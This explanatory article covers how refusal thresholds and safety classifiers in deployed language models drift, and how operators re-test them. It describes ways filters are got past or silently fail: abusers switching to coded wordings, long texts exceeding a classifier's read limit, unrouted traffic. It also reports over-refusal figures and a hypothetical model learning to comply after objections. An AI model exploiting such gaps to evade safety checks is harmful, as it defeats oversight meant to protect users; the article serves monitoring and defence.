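# Drift and periodic re-testing of refusal and filter thresholds in deployed AI systems

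## Safety thresholds and the ways they can be wrong

Companies that deploy large language models (systems such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which write text in reply to a user's request) refuse requests their policies forbid, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computers, and let the rest through. A threshold separates the two. Some thresholds are numbers used by a classifier, a program that scores each exchange by how likely it is to violate a policy. The classifier blocks exchanges that score at or above the threshold or sends them on for closer inspection. A model also declines requests itself, in ordinary prose, because its developer trained it to. Its implicit threshold is the point at which it starts to decline.

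Operators usually measure how well a threshold works before launch, but the result holds only for the traffic, model and software at that time. As these change, a mechanism's error rates can change too, even if the threshold stays the same. This is called drift. The remedy is to re-test, on a schedule or when triggered, by measuring the error rates on labelled examples, which are exchanges where people have already decided the right outcome. Anyone planning or judging re-tests first needs to know which mechanism produced a given refusal.

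### Three places where a request can stop

An input classifier checks the request and can block it before the model replies. If the request passes, the model may still refuse it. An output filter then checks the reply and can withhold it or cut it off.

In practice, input and output filtering overlap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replaced an input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which first scores the request alone and then keeps scoring it together with the reply as the reply is generated. For customers, this means a classifier can end a reply partway through, as Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* explains. OpenAI instead offers developers moderation scores for both the request and the reply, but its model generates as normal, so the developer has to choose a threshold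 and act on it.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, once each. The test sets labelled 5,914 of the prompts benign, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the input classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790. A single "refusal rate" for Opus 5 would be about 21%, but half of it would come from the classifier rather than the model. Of the 794 prompts the classifier blocked, 517 were labelled benign.

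The split differs greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks and 1,029 written refusals, while Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks and 1,990 written refusals. Counting only written refusals can therefore distort a comparison. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% and Opus 5 only 59.7%. Opus 5 looks much laxer if one leaves out the 34.6% of prompts that the classifier had already stopped. Drift over time could also go unnoticed, because the total can stay the same when a classifier blocks more and a model refuses less.

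*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far smaller share of blocks, 2%, across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts. The models declined in writing 77% of the time, complied fully 17% and complied partly 4%. The share of blocks evidently depends on which models a study picks and how it accesses them. Anyone running a re-test also has to decide beforehand whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

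An operator can tell the layers apart only if the logs record which one acted. Jordan used the metadata that providers return with each reply, such as stop reasons and error codes. Anthropic notes that, with Claude, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both have the stop reason "refusal", and that a second field names the classifier responsible. If a log keeps the stop reason but not the second field, the two can't be distinguished later. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also shows customers how to send a blocked request to another Claude model. If that model is less capable, the arrangement is a fallback, and the user may get an answer without ever learning that a classifier blocked the original request.

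### From a score to a decision

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the decision rule in its usual form. (The "probes" of the title are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, not test inputs.) The system acts on a request x if

σ(f(x) + b) > τ

where f(x) is the classifier's raw score, b is a constant that training fixes, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. Training settles everything except τ, which people choose afterwards. With τ at 0.5, a request that scores 0.51 gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.99, and one that scores 0.49 goes through.

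Many systems have more than one threshold. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested passes requests that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper one as attacks, and sends those in between to a slower language model that uses more compute. Anthropic's system likewise runs a classifier that uses very little compute on every exchange, and a stronger one on whatever the first flags, which was about 5.5% of traffic in a month of live running. An exchange that the first classifier wrongly passes never reaches the stronger one, so improving the stronger one would not catch it.

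The choice of τ depends on a judgement about which errors are worse. Kramár and colleagues picked the value that minimised a weighted sum of errors on a validation set, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Cunningham and colleagues started from the effect on users. For their first comparison, they set thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method fixes the refusal rate on one set of chats but sets no target for the share of attacks caught.

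### Counting the errors

In this invented example, an operator runs one classifier over one million exchanges a day, of which 100 violate the policy. The base rate, the share of all exchanges that violate the policy, is therefore 1 in 10,000. The classifier's recall, the share of violating exchanges it catches, is 95%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it wrongly blocks, is 0.1%.

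Each day the classifier catches 95 violating exchanges and misses 5. It also blocks 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. So it blocks roughly 1,095 exchanges in all, and only 95 of those blocks are right. That share, 95 out of 1,095 or close to 9%, is the precision. In general, with base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Precision is 9% almost entirely because violations are rare, not because the classifier is broken. If the number of violating exchanges doubled to 200 a day and the classifier stayed the same, precision would rise to about 16%. For this reason, the operator in the example has committed to a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.2%, but has set no limit on precision.

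Moving the threshold cannot improve both figures at once. A lower threshold catches more violations and blocks more harmless exchanges, and a higher one does the reverse. The outer rows of this table are as invented as the middle one:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 97% | 0.3% | 97 | 3 | about 3,000 | 3% |
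| Current | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 5 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Higher | 88% | 0.05% | 88 | 12 | about 500 | 15% |

The lower setting exceeds the limit on false positives, and the higher one falls short of the required recall. Compared with the higher setting, the lower one catches two more harmful exchanges a day but turns away 2,000 more harmless users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two exchanges could lead to. It plainly isn't for a spam filter, but it might be for a filter that blocks help with a biological weapon. Only a better classifier can raise recall and reduce false positives at the same time.

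Recall and the false-positive rate are steadier than precision, but they are still averages over a mixture of traffic, so a change in the mixture is enough to move them. At a single threshold, the classifier that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.71% of harmless security questions and 11.48% of harmless security conversations with several turns. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns. A reported false-positive rate of 0.7% therefore means little without a description of the traffic on which it was measured.

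Cunningham and colleagues found the same dependence. They set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on real production traffic the older one refused 0.073% and the one with the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow run from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which its decisions were recorded but not enforced. These are flag rates, which count correct and mistaken flags together. When violations are rare, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate, as in the invented example, where they are 0.11% and 0.10%. A flag rate is almost useless for estimating recall, though, because a classifier that missed every violation in the example would still flag 0.10%.

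Scores are well calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 80% of exchanges scored 0.8 violate. This too depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier's scores are well calibrated on a training set in which half the examples violate. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that the exchange violates. In the example's traffic, violating exchanges are about 10,000 times rarer than harmless ones. If nothing else differs, the same score there means odds of about 1 to 100, or a 1% chance. The score still ranks exchanges correctly and a threshold on it still works, but the score is no longer a probability. Engineers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold when they tune it to hit a target rate, as Cunningham and colleagues do. A threshold can hit its target even when the scores are badly calibrated in the statistical sense.

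### A refusal without a number

This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to refusals that the model writes, which have no τ to look up and no score in the log. An operator has to infer the implicit threshold by sending prompts graded by severity and seeing where the refusal rate climbs. Jordan's results allow a rough version of this. PHTest contains prompts that tend to look unsafe, with one part labelled benign and another controversial, and HarmBench supplies harmful prompts. The figures are the percentage of prompts that each model refused in writing.

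| Model | PHTest, benign | PHTest, controversial | HarmBench, harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.7 | 20.1 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.3 | 10.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 8.4 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6 | 4.4 | 71.2 |

Haiku 4.5 starts refusing earliest. It refused a fifth of the controversial prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer than one in twenty. For all four models, the refusal rate rises most steeply between the controversial and harmful sets, but three grades of prompt are too few to locate the rise more exactly. If one of these models refused 30% of the same controversial prompts six months later, the operator would know that the model's implicit threshold had become stricter.

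Refusal also depends on a request's topic, so severity is not a single scale. Li and colleagues found that models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of those for specialised advice, although a classifier had labelled every prompt in the set unsafe. The kind of output requested matters too. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic; 263 no longer drew any refusal. A model therefore has something more like a separate threshold for each topic and each kind of request, and a graded set has to vary one factor at a time.

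An implicit threshold is also a probability of refusal under stated conditions, so a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Jordan put refused prompts from outside the harmful set to the models again, four times each. For Opus 5, 30 of the 297 prompts with usable results got a mixture of refusals and answers. Jordan treats such shares as orders of magnitude only, since they depend on how one counts replies on which the graders disagree. Earlier turns in the conversation also change the probability of refusal. On 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when there were no earlier turns and 65.8% of the time after it had met a more extreme version of the same question. A re-test therefore has to reproduce the conditions of the last one to be comparable with it. If the threshold turns out to be wrong, the operator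 has to change the model's instructions or the developer has to train it again, because there is no numeric setting to adjust.

### Gradual drift and unrevealed failure

The classifier in the invented example blocks about 1,095 exchanges a day. If it stopped working altogether, the count would drop to zero and someone would notice within hours. Daily use doesn't reveal gradual drift, which is the typical problem with a heavily used mechanism. Suppose recall falls from 95% to 85% over several months. The classifier is then well below the required accuracy and misses 15 violating exchanges a day instead of 5. But the daily count of blocks falls only from 1,095 to 1,085, and a count of that size varies by about 33 either way through chance alone.

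Output filters can be standby mechanisms, which act so rarely that normal operation does not show whether they work. Jordan reports four output-filter events in 45,984 conversations, of which three were with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one was with Haiku 4.5. So few events would be equally expected if the earlier layers left the filters little to catch or if the filters had been disconnected. If a software update stops sending text to a filter, for example, the filter can suddenly go from working fully to catching nothing without any count changing. This is called an unrevealed failure because it stays unnoticed until a test or a real need exposes it.

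Busy mechanisms can also have unrevealed failures in areas where they rarely act. If 2% of the exchanges in the example arrive through a separate voice product and the classifier stops receiving them, the daily count falls by about 22, which is again within the noise. So it is safer to check how often the mechanism acts for each route into the system and each kind of violation than to judge the whole classifier by its overall activity.

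The two problems need different tests. An operator needs many labelled violations and some statistics to tell a recall of 95% from one of 85%. A single test input that should be blocked is often enough to reveal a mechanism that has stopped working entirely, if someone sends it through the live system. Without that test the failure persists, and in a standby mechanism it can last until the first serious attempt to misuse the model.

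## What makes a threshold drift

Common causes of threshold drift are changes in the traffic, the model that supplies a classifier's inputs, the guarded model itself, the written policy, or the software that connects them. Most of these changes alter the exchanges or the scores. A new policy changes only which decisions count as errors, so it doesn't affect the daily number of blocks.

### Traffic and abuse change

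People who want forbidden help learn which wordings a classifier blocks and try others. Suppose 20 of the 100 daily violations in the invented example move to a new coded wording, and the classifier catches only 9 of those 20. It still catches 76 of the other 80, so its recall falls from 95% to 85%, a drop too small to stand out in the daily count of blocks. Changes in harmless traffic can also raise the false-positive rate, for example if new users ask innocent questions that resemble attacks.

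In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how well different measurements reveal such changes in toxic online comments. They trained a small language model on early comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from news sites, set its threshold for a recall of at least 85%, and then ran it on comments from 2017. In a second experiment, they trained the classifier on another collection, Jigsaw, and tested it on DynaHate, which contains hate speech collected to challenge classifiers.

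DriftGuard compares each new batch of comments with a reference batch in five ways. It measures the distance between the two batches' frequencies of short character sequences, the change in attacks on people's identity, and the change in the classifier's uncertainty. For a comment with toxic probability p, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5. DriftGuard also tracks how much toxicity the classifier predicts and what share of all comments are toxic but missed. Two of the five have two versions each, which makes seven measurements, and any one of them can raise an alarm.

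| Measurement | Needs human labels | Civil Comments, 2017 | DynaHate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between texts | No | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Change in rate of identity attacks | Yes | +0.0325, alarm | not available |
| Change in mean identity-attack score | Yes | +0.0313, alarm | not available |
| Change in mean entropy | No | +0.0065 | +0.2188, alarm |
| Change in mean toxic probability | No | −0.0007 | +0.1409, alarm |
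| Change in share flagged as toxic | No | −0.0011 | +0.1653, alarm |
| Change in share toxic but missed | Yes | +0.0123, alarm | +0.1311, alarm |

On the later Civil Comments, the classifier missed more toxic comments than before while flagging almost exactly the same share of all comments. Only measurements that required human labels raised an alarm; the four that an operator could compute from live traffic alone did not.

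The loss was small, though, with recall on the 2017 comments at 84.5%, just under the 85% target. The share of comments that are toxic but missed can also rise when a batch contains more toxic comments, even if recall stays the same. On DynaHate, recall was only 71.1%, and the reported averages imply that the classifier wrongly flagged more than 60% of the harmless comments. But this experiment swapped one dataset for another, so it doesn't measure how far language drifts in a year.

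After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains part of the classifier on 800 recent labelled examples. The target mix is 35% toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, 25% likely misses that involve identity, 25% harmless comments it is likely to flag, and 15% uncertain cases. Retraining raised recall to 87.8% on Civil Comments and 85.2% on DynaHate. Xin and colleagues also report that this method beat retraining on randomly chosen examples, but their figures give random selection both lower recall and a smaller share of missed toxic comments, which is impossible on the same test set.

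### An update to the model that feeds the classifier

Some classifiers take as input numbers that a language model computes from the text, rather than the text itself. These numbers may be the model's internal activations or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text). After an update to that model, the same text produces different numbers, but the classifier still applies its old weights and threshold.

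This can do damage by scrambling the scores, so that harmful exchanges no longer score above harmless ones, or by moving all the scores up or down together. The usual measure of ranking, ROC-AUC, detects only the scrambling. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It doesn't use a threshold, and adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

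Such a shift can still make a threshold block too many harmless exchanges. If the harmless scores in the invented example follow a bell curve, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is 3.09 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by 0.21 standard deviations doubles the rate to 0.2%, the operator's limit. A rise of half a standard deviation increases it to about 0.48%, or 4,800 harmless exchanges blocked a day.

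Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report severe scrambling. They took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and computed an embedding of each with two models from the Qwen family. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted coordinates and turns the sum into a probability. To imitate updates, they kept the classifier fixed and disturbed the embeddings of the test comments:

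z′ = (z + ε) / |z + ε|, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

They added independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the embedding z, then scaled the result back to length 1. In other runs, they added one fixed vector to every embedding or applied a random rotation.

ROC-AUC fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01. Sahoo and colleagues report that it fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, when σ was 0.02. Mean confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it picks, fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier had a confidence of at least 0.8 in 72% of its errors, and it was right only 56% of the time when its confidence was 90%. An operator who monitored only mean confidence would have seen a moderate drop, even though the classifier had stopped working.

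Random noise may look nothing like a real update, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. They list the size of drift in production updates among their "critical unknowns".

The noise was also much larger than the study describes. The study equates σ = 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but the noise applies to each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Against an embedding of length 1, that is a rotation of about 31°, which makes the collapse less surprising. The study also reports a collapse after adding the same small vector to every embedding. That result is harder to accept, because such a shift should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect ROC-AUC. The study does show that high confidence is no evidence of accuracy, but operators can't use its figure of 0.02 to judge how dangerous the next update will be.

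Tests on real updates gave different results. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of openly available models and set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They then replaced each model with its successor and changed nothing else. Across 18 tests on 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a check of ranking alone would have passed all 18.

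The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the untuned base model. Scores had moved up, which also raised recall from about 40% to 79%. The opposite happened between two versions of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, where recall halved, from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value.

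Most of the increases came from replacing a base model with an instruction-tuned one, which an operator of a live chatbot would rarely do. Four tests covered the more common change from one released chat model to the next. The false-positive rate more than doubled in one, recall halved in another, and the other two changed little. Four tests are too few to estimate a failure rate, but these results are enough to justify re-testing after an update.

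Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in the false-positive rate by the mean and spread of harmless inputs' scores. Their explanation was accurate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed substantially.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that updates can also make classifiers worse at ranking inputs. Duan tested classifiers for four tasks, such as recognising harmful prompts and personal data, on two models. ROC-AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, which trains a model further, depending on the method. Across all updates, median recall on harmful prompts dropped by 10 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%. Retraining the classifiers on the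 updated models recovered almost all of the lost performance, so the updated activations still contained the information, but the old classifiers could no longer use it properly.

Duan's classifiers were probably more fragile than Shire and Kim's. He trained each on at most 700 examples and counted results from six layers of the model, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples and, for their main results, the layer that had worked best before the update. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also carried classifiers over from four base models to their successors. According to Shire and Kim, he judged the classifiers reusable by ROC-AUC, but on some successors they flagged more prompts that sounded harmful but were harmless.

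A shift of this kind is sudden and fairly easy for the operator to see. If the classifier in the invented example changed as the second Mistral classifier did, it would catch about 47 violations a day and wrongly block about 55 harmless exchanges. Total daily blocks would fall from 1,095 to about 100 on the day of the update, which someone could mistake for a welcome drop in false alarms.

### An update to the guarded model

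An update to the model that answers users can change its implicit threshold, and a customer may not know of the update if the provider doesn't announce it. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, measured such changes in four families of models that accept images and text. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts used text alone and half combined text with an image. Ford and colleagues sent the same prompts to four models and later to their successors. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5 and marked generic refusals. This produced 82,256 ratings.

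The percentages below follow from the study's counts of ratings. A rating "found harm" if it was 2 or higher.

| Older and newer model | Marked as refusals | Found harm, all ratings | Found harm, refusals left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19% → 27% | 52% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 11% → 19% | 12% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62% → 55% | 64% → 55% |
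| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 39% → 34% | 56% → 56% |

The newer GPT, Claude and Pixtral models refused less than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more. Ford and colleagues write that Claude refused most in both phases, but by their counts GPT-4o refused most in the first phase and Qwen Omni refused most in the second.

Harm scores alone would give a misleading account of these updates, because a refusal gets the same score as a helpful and harmless answer. By the overall score, GPT became more harmful. But GPT-5 answered nearly everything, and raters found harm in a much smaller share of its answers than of GPT-4o's. The share of ratings in the two most severe grades fell as well, from 9.4% to 5.5%. Qwen improved by the overall score only because it refused more often; when it did answer, raters found harm just as often as before. Claude both refused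 less and gave harmful answers more often. An operator would respond differently to each of these cases. (The comparison without refusals is not exact, since the older and newer models answered different subsets of the prompts.)

An average over prompts can also hide changes. GPT's rate of harmful replies rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images and fell from 30% to 26% on text-only prompts. A re-test that used only text prompts would have shown a slight improvement.

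Some of the differences may come from the method. Seventeen people rated the first set of replies and twelve rated the second. Raters marked only generic refusals, so a model that switched to declining with an explanation would also appear to refuse less. Some of the newer models were also not direct replacements; Pixtral Large, for example, is much bigger than Pixtral 12B. Still, a fall from 62.8% to 0.4% is too large to ignore, whatever its causes.

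A change in the guarded model also affects the filters around it. When a model refuses less, the output filter receives answers where it used to receive refusals. If this doubled the number of violating exchanges in the example from 100 to 200 a day, a classifier with an unchanged recall of 95% would miss 10 a day instead of 5, even though the classifier itself had not drifted. The classifier's error rates could also change if the new model's writing style differs from that of the replies the operator used to train the classifier.

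All these updates replace one fixed model with another, so the change happens all at once. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how refusals could instead erode gradually. If a model kept learning from its users, and most of those who objected to a refusal had legitimate reasons, it might learn to comply whenever someone objected. This case is hypothetical, and the essay notes that the leading models do not yet learn continually at scale.

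### A new policy with an old classifier

A change to the written policy changes the right outcome for some exchanges, but the classifier keeps applying the old policy until someone retrains it. Suppose the operator in the example forbids another category of request, which accounts for 50 exchanges a day, and the classifier already blocks 5 of them. There are now 150 violations a day, and the classifier catches 100. Its recall has fallen from 95% to 67%, although its scores and decisions are the same as the day before.

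A narrower policy has the opposite effect. If the operator allows a category that made up 20 of the original 100 violations, the classifier will still block about 19 of those exchanges every day, and these are now false positives. They add only about 0.002 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so the rate still looks acceptable even though the system blocks 95% of the newly permitted requests.

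Re-testing can miss this problem. If the labelled examples still follow the old policy, the re-test will again give a recall of 95%, so someone has to relabel them under the new policy first. The problem can also arise when an operator uses someone else's classifier. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's openly available safety classifier, out of their main comparisons because the releases had changed the list of hazards as well as the model. If an operator installs such a release without comparing that list with its own policy, the two can diverge even though the policy has not changed.

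A model's own refusals have the same problem, because its training reflects the policy of that time.

### Changes in the surrounding software

A classifier rarely receives just the words a user typed. Software wraps them in a template that marks who is speaking and adds standing instructions, called a system prompt. It may also cut long texts to fit, and it decides which classifier and model each request goes to. An engineer can change any of this without thinking of it as a safety change.

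Shire and Kim offer some indirect evidence that templates affect the false-positive rate. In three of the nine tests in their second group, the text surrounding the user's prompt changed along with the model. One update added a default block of system text, and the false-positive rate more than doubled. Another replaced plain text with a chat template, and the rate rose almost sixfold. A third only reworded the system text, and the rate hardly moved. Only one of the six tests without such a change showed a large shift. Shire and Kim did not separate the effect of the text from that of the new model, but an operator can do so by running the same labelled examples through the old and new templates on one model.

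A simpler failure occurs when a product starts to accept whole documents but the classifier still reads only the beginning, so it misses any violation further on. The classifier in *DriftGuard* reads at most 192 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Sahoo and colleagues cut their texts at 256, though neither limit matters much for short comments. If a tenth of the violating exchanges in the example had their violations past the limit, recall would fall from 95% to about 86%, but the count of blocks would fall by only 9 or 10 a day. Faulty routing has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of a voice product whose exchanges no longer reach the classifier.

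Some technical changes seem nearly harmless. Shire and Kim ran one model on two generations of graphics processor. Its activations were identical at only 1 of the 17 layers they checked, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%. Duan ran a fine-tuned model both with the new weights kept separate and with them merged into the old ones, and found almost no difference in the classifiers' accuracy. It therefore makes sense to spend more of a re-testing budget on changes to the text a classifier receives, or to a model's training, than on hardware changes.

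### How the causes compare

A single release can include a new model, a new template and a new policy, and their effects can cancel out in the totals. The first visible signs in this table therefore suggest where to look but cannot identify a cause on their own.

| Cause | Speed | Direction of error | First visible sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic and abuse change | Usually gradual | More misses as abuse adapts; more wrongful blocks if harmless use changes | Often none in the totals; misses found by human reviewers, or complaints from new groups of users |
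| Update to the model that feeds a classifier | Step | Either way; more wrongful blocks in most of Shire and Kim's tests | A jump or drop in blocks on the day of the update |
| Update to the guarded model | Step | Either way, and sometimes different for text and images | A change in written refusals, or in how often the output filter acts |
| New policy, old classifier | Step | More misses if the policy widens; more wrongful blocks if it narrows | None in scores or counts; reviewers who apply the new policy disagree with the classifier |
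| Change in surrounding software | Step | More misses if text is cut or bypasses the classifier; either way if a template changes | A drop in blocks on one route or for long texts, often too small to see in the total |

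## Measuring accuracy at a re-test

A jump in blocks or a run of complaints can suggest drift, but neither tells the operator what the error rates are. A re-test measures them in six steps:

1. Freeze the configuration and record it.
2. Assemble a set of violating exchanges and a set of harmless ones.
3. Run both sets through the whole live path.
4. Label the outcome for each item.
5. Compute recall and the false-positive rate, each with an interval that allows for chance.
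6. Break both figures down by language, topic and user group.

### Preparing the test

The record should cover the versions of the model, classifier and policy, the threshold, the text templates, the routing and the settings of the test itself. Without it, nobody can tell whether a different result came from the system or from the test. Customers of another company's model can freeze only part of this. Of the nine models that Jordan tested, only GPT-5 mini was a fixed snapshot, and the providers can change what runs under the other eight names. The limit on reply length can also matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol returned no visible text when the limit was below 1,024 tokens because its hidden reasoning used up the allowance. If someone lowered the limit between two tests, the empty replies could look like new refusals.

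The source of the test items can decide the result. If the operator takes violating examples from the classifier's past blocks, recall will be close to 100%, because the classifier has already caught them all. Likewise, harmless examples taken from traffic that the classifier let through will give a false-positive rate close to zero. It is better to collect violations from user reports, human audits and specialists who write new ones, and to sample harmless exchanges at random before the classifier acts. People then label both sets under the current written policy.

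Public test sets are easier to get and can expose gross faults. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) puts seven of them into a common format, with about 200 items each, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. An operator who saw only their overall accuracy, 54% and 68%, wouldn't know that the first model flags too much and the second too little. But sets of this size are too small to check the limits in the running example. If a classifier blocks none of 100 harmless items, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below 3%, which is 15 times the limit of 0.2%.

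### Running and labelling the items

Test items should enter the system where users' requests do, so that they pass through the same templates, routing and filters. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts. In one part of it, the great majority of refusals by Anthropic's models were blocks from the company's content filter and never reached the judges. A test that discarded such responses as technical errors would have missed most of the refusals.

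Logs show which requests were blocked, but refusals that a model writes have to be identified from their text. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the usual options: a list of typical phrases, a classifier trained to detect refusals, or a language model that acts as a judge. Phrase lists cost almost nothing, but they can overcount or undercount refusals. For GPT-5 mini, Jordan's phrase list gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, which declines more conversationally, the phrase list gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5% (790 of the 6,870 prompts that the input classifier had let through). GPT-5 mini therefore refused nearly five times as often as Opus 5 according to the phrase list, but less than twice as often according to the judges.

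Phrase lists did better in other comparisons. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled replies to 450 prompts. Phrase matching agreed with their consensus on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 96.3%. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 replies that a phrase filter had flagged. Of these, 63 were refusals, and the other four had the phrase in the middle of a real answer. The check covers false alarms but not refusals the filter missed.

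*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching as easy to reproduce, and notes that the alternative it tried, LlamaGuard-3, usually understated refusals by fine-tuned models. On a base model without instruction tuning, however, phrase matching found a refusal rate of 0.4% and LlamaGuard-3 found 3.2%, apparently because the model rarely used the standard phrases. This is a serious problem for re-tests, because an update can change how a model words its refusals, and phrase matching can then show false drift or miss real drift. Phrase matching is good enough for frequent checks on one fixed model, but not for comparing a model with its successor.

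The models that judge replies should also be checked against human labels. Jordan had each reply judged by two models, neither made by the company whose model was under test, then labelled 100 replies by hand, most of them chosen because they were difficult. The judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and their verdict matched Jordan's label on 81 of these, or 91%. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply as at least a partial refusal and Jordan labelled it as compliance, so the judges probably overcount refusals somewhat.

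A judge may also decline to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none. Suppose a judge gives no verdict on 250 of 1,000 replies and labels 75 of the other 750 as refusals. If the operator drops the missing verdicts, the refusal rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%, even if every verdict is right. People should label those 250 replies, since a judge probably declines sensitive items most often, and refusals are common on those items too.

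Judges can become unavailable between tests. For a later part of *RefusalBench*, two of the three original judges had to be replaced, and problems with the new ones led to a narrower definition of refusal. An operator who replaces judges should also have the new ones label some of the old replies, to see how much of any change in results comes from the judges rather than the system.

### How many items a re-test needs

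If the example's classifier had a true recall of only 90%, the lowest the operator accepts, its chance of catching n violating items in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. A classifier that catches 29 out of 29 has therefore shown a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence. In general, if e is the highest acceptable error rate, a test that allows no errors needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e).

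For a false-positive rate of at most 0.2%, e is 0.002 and n is 1,497 harmless items.

These are the smallest possible tests, and a healthy classifier usually fails them. With a true recall of 95%, it has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 violations. With a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, it has a 22% chance of blocking none of the 1,497 harmless items. It would pass both tests about one time in 20. Larger sets can support the same claims while allowing some errors:

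| Claim, with 95% confidence | Items | Errors allowed | Chance that the example's classifier passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall at least 90% | 29 | 0 | 23% |
| Recall at least 90% | 150 | 8 | 66% |
| Recall at least 90% | 300 | 21 | 95% |
| False-positive rate at most 0.2% | 1,497 | 0 | 22% |
| False-positive rate at most 0.2% | 15,000 | 20 | 92% |

Detecting a decline is a different question from proving that recall is above a limit. To detect a fall from p₀ = 95% to p₁ = 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success (the test's power), the usual approximation is

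n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 150.

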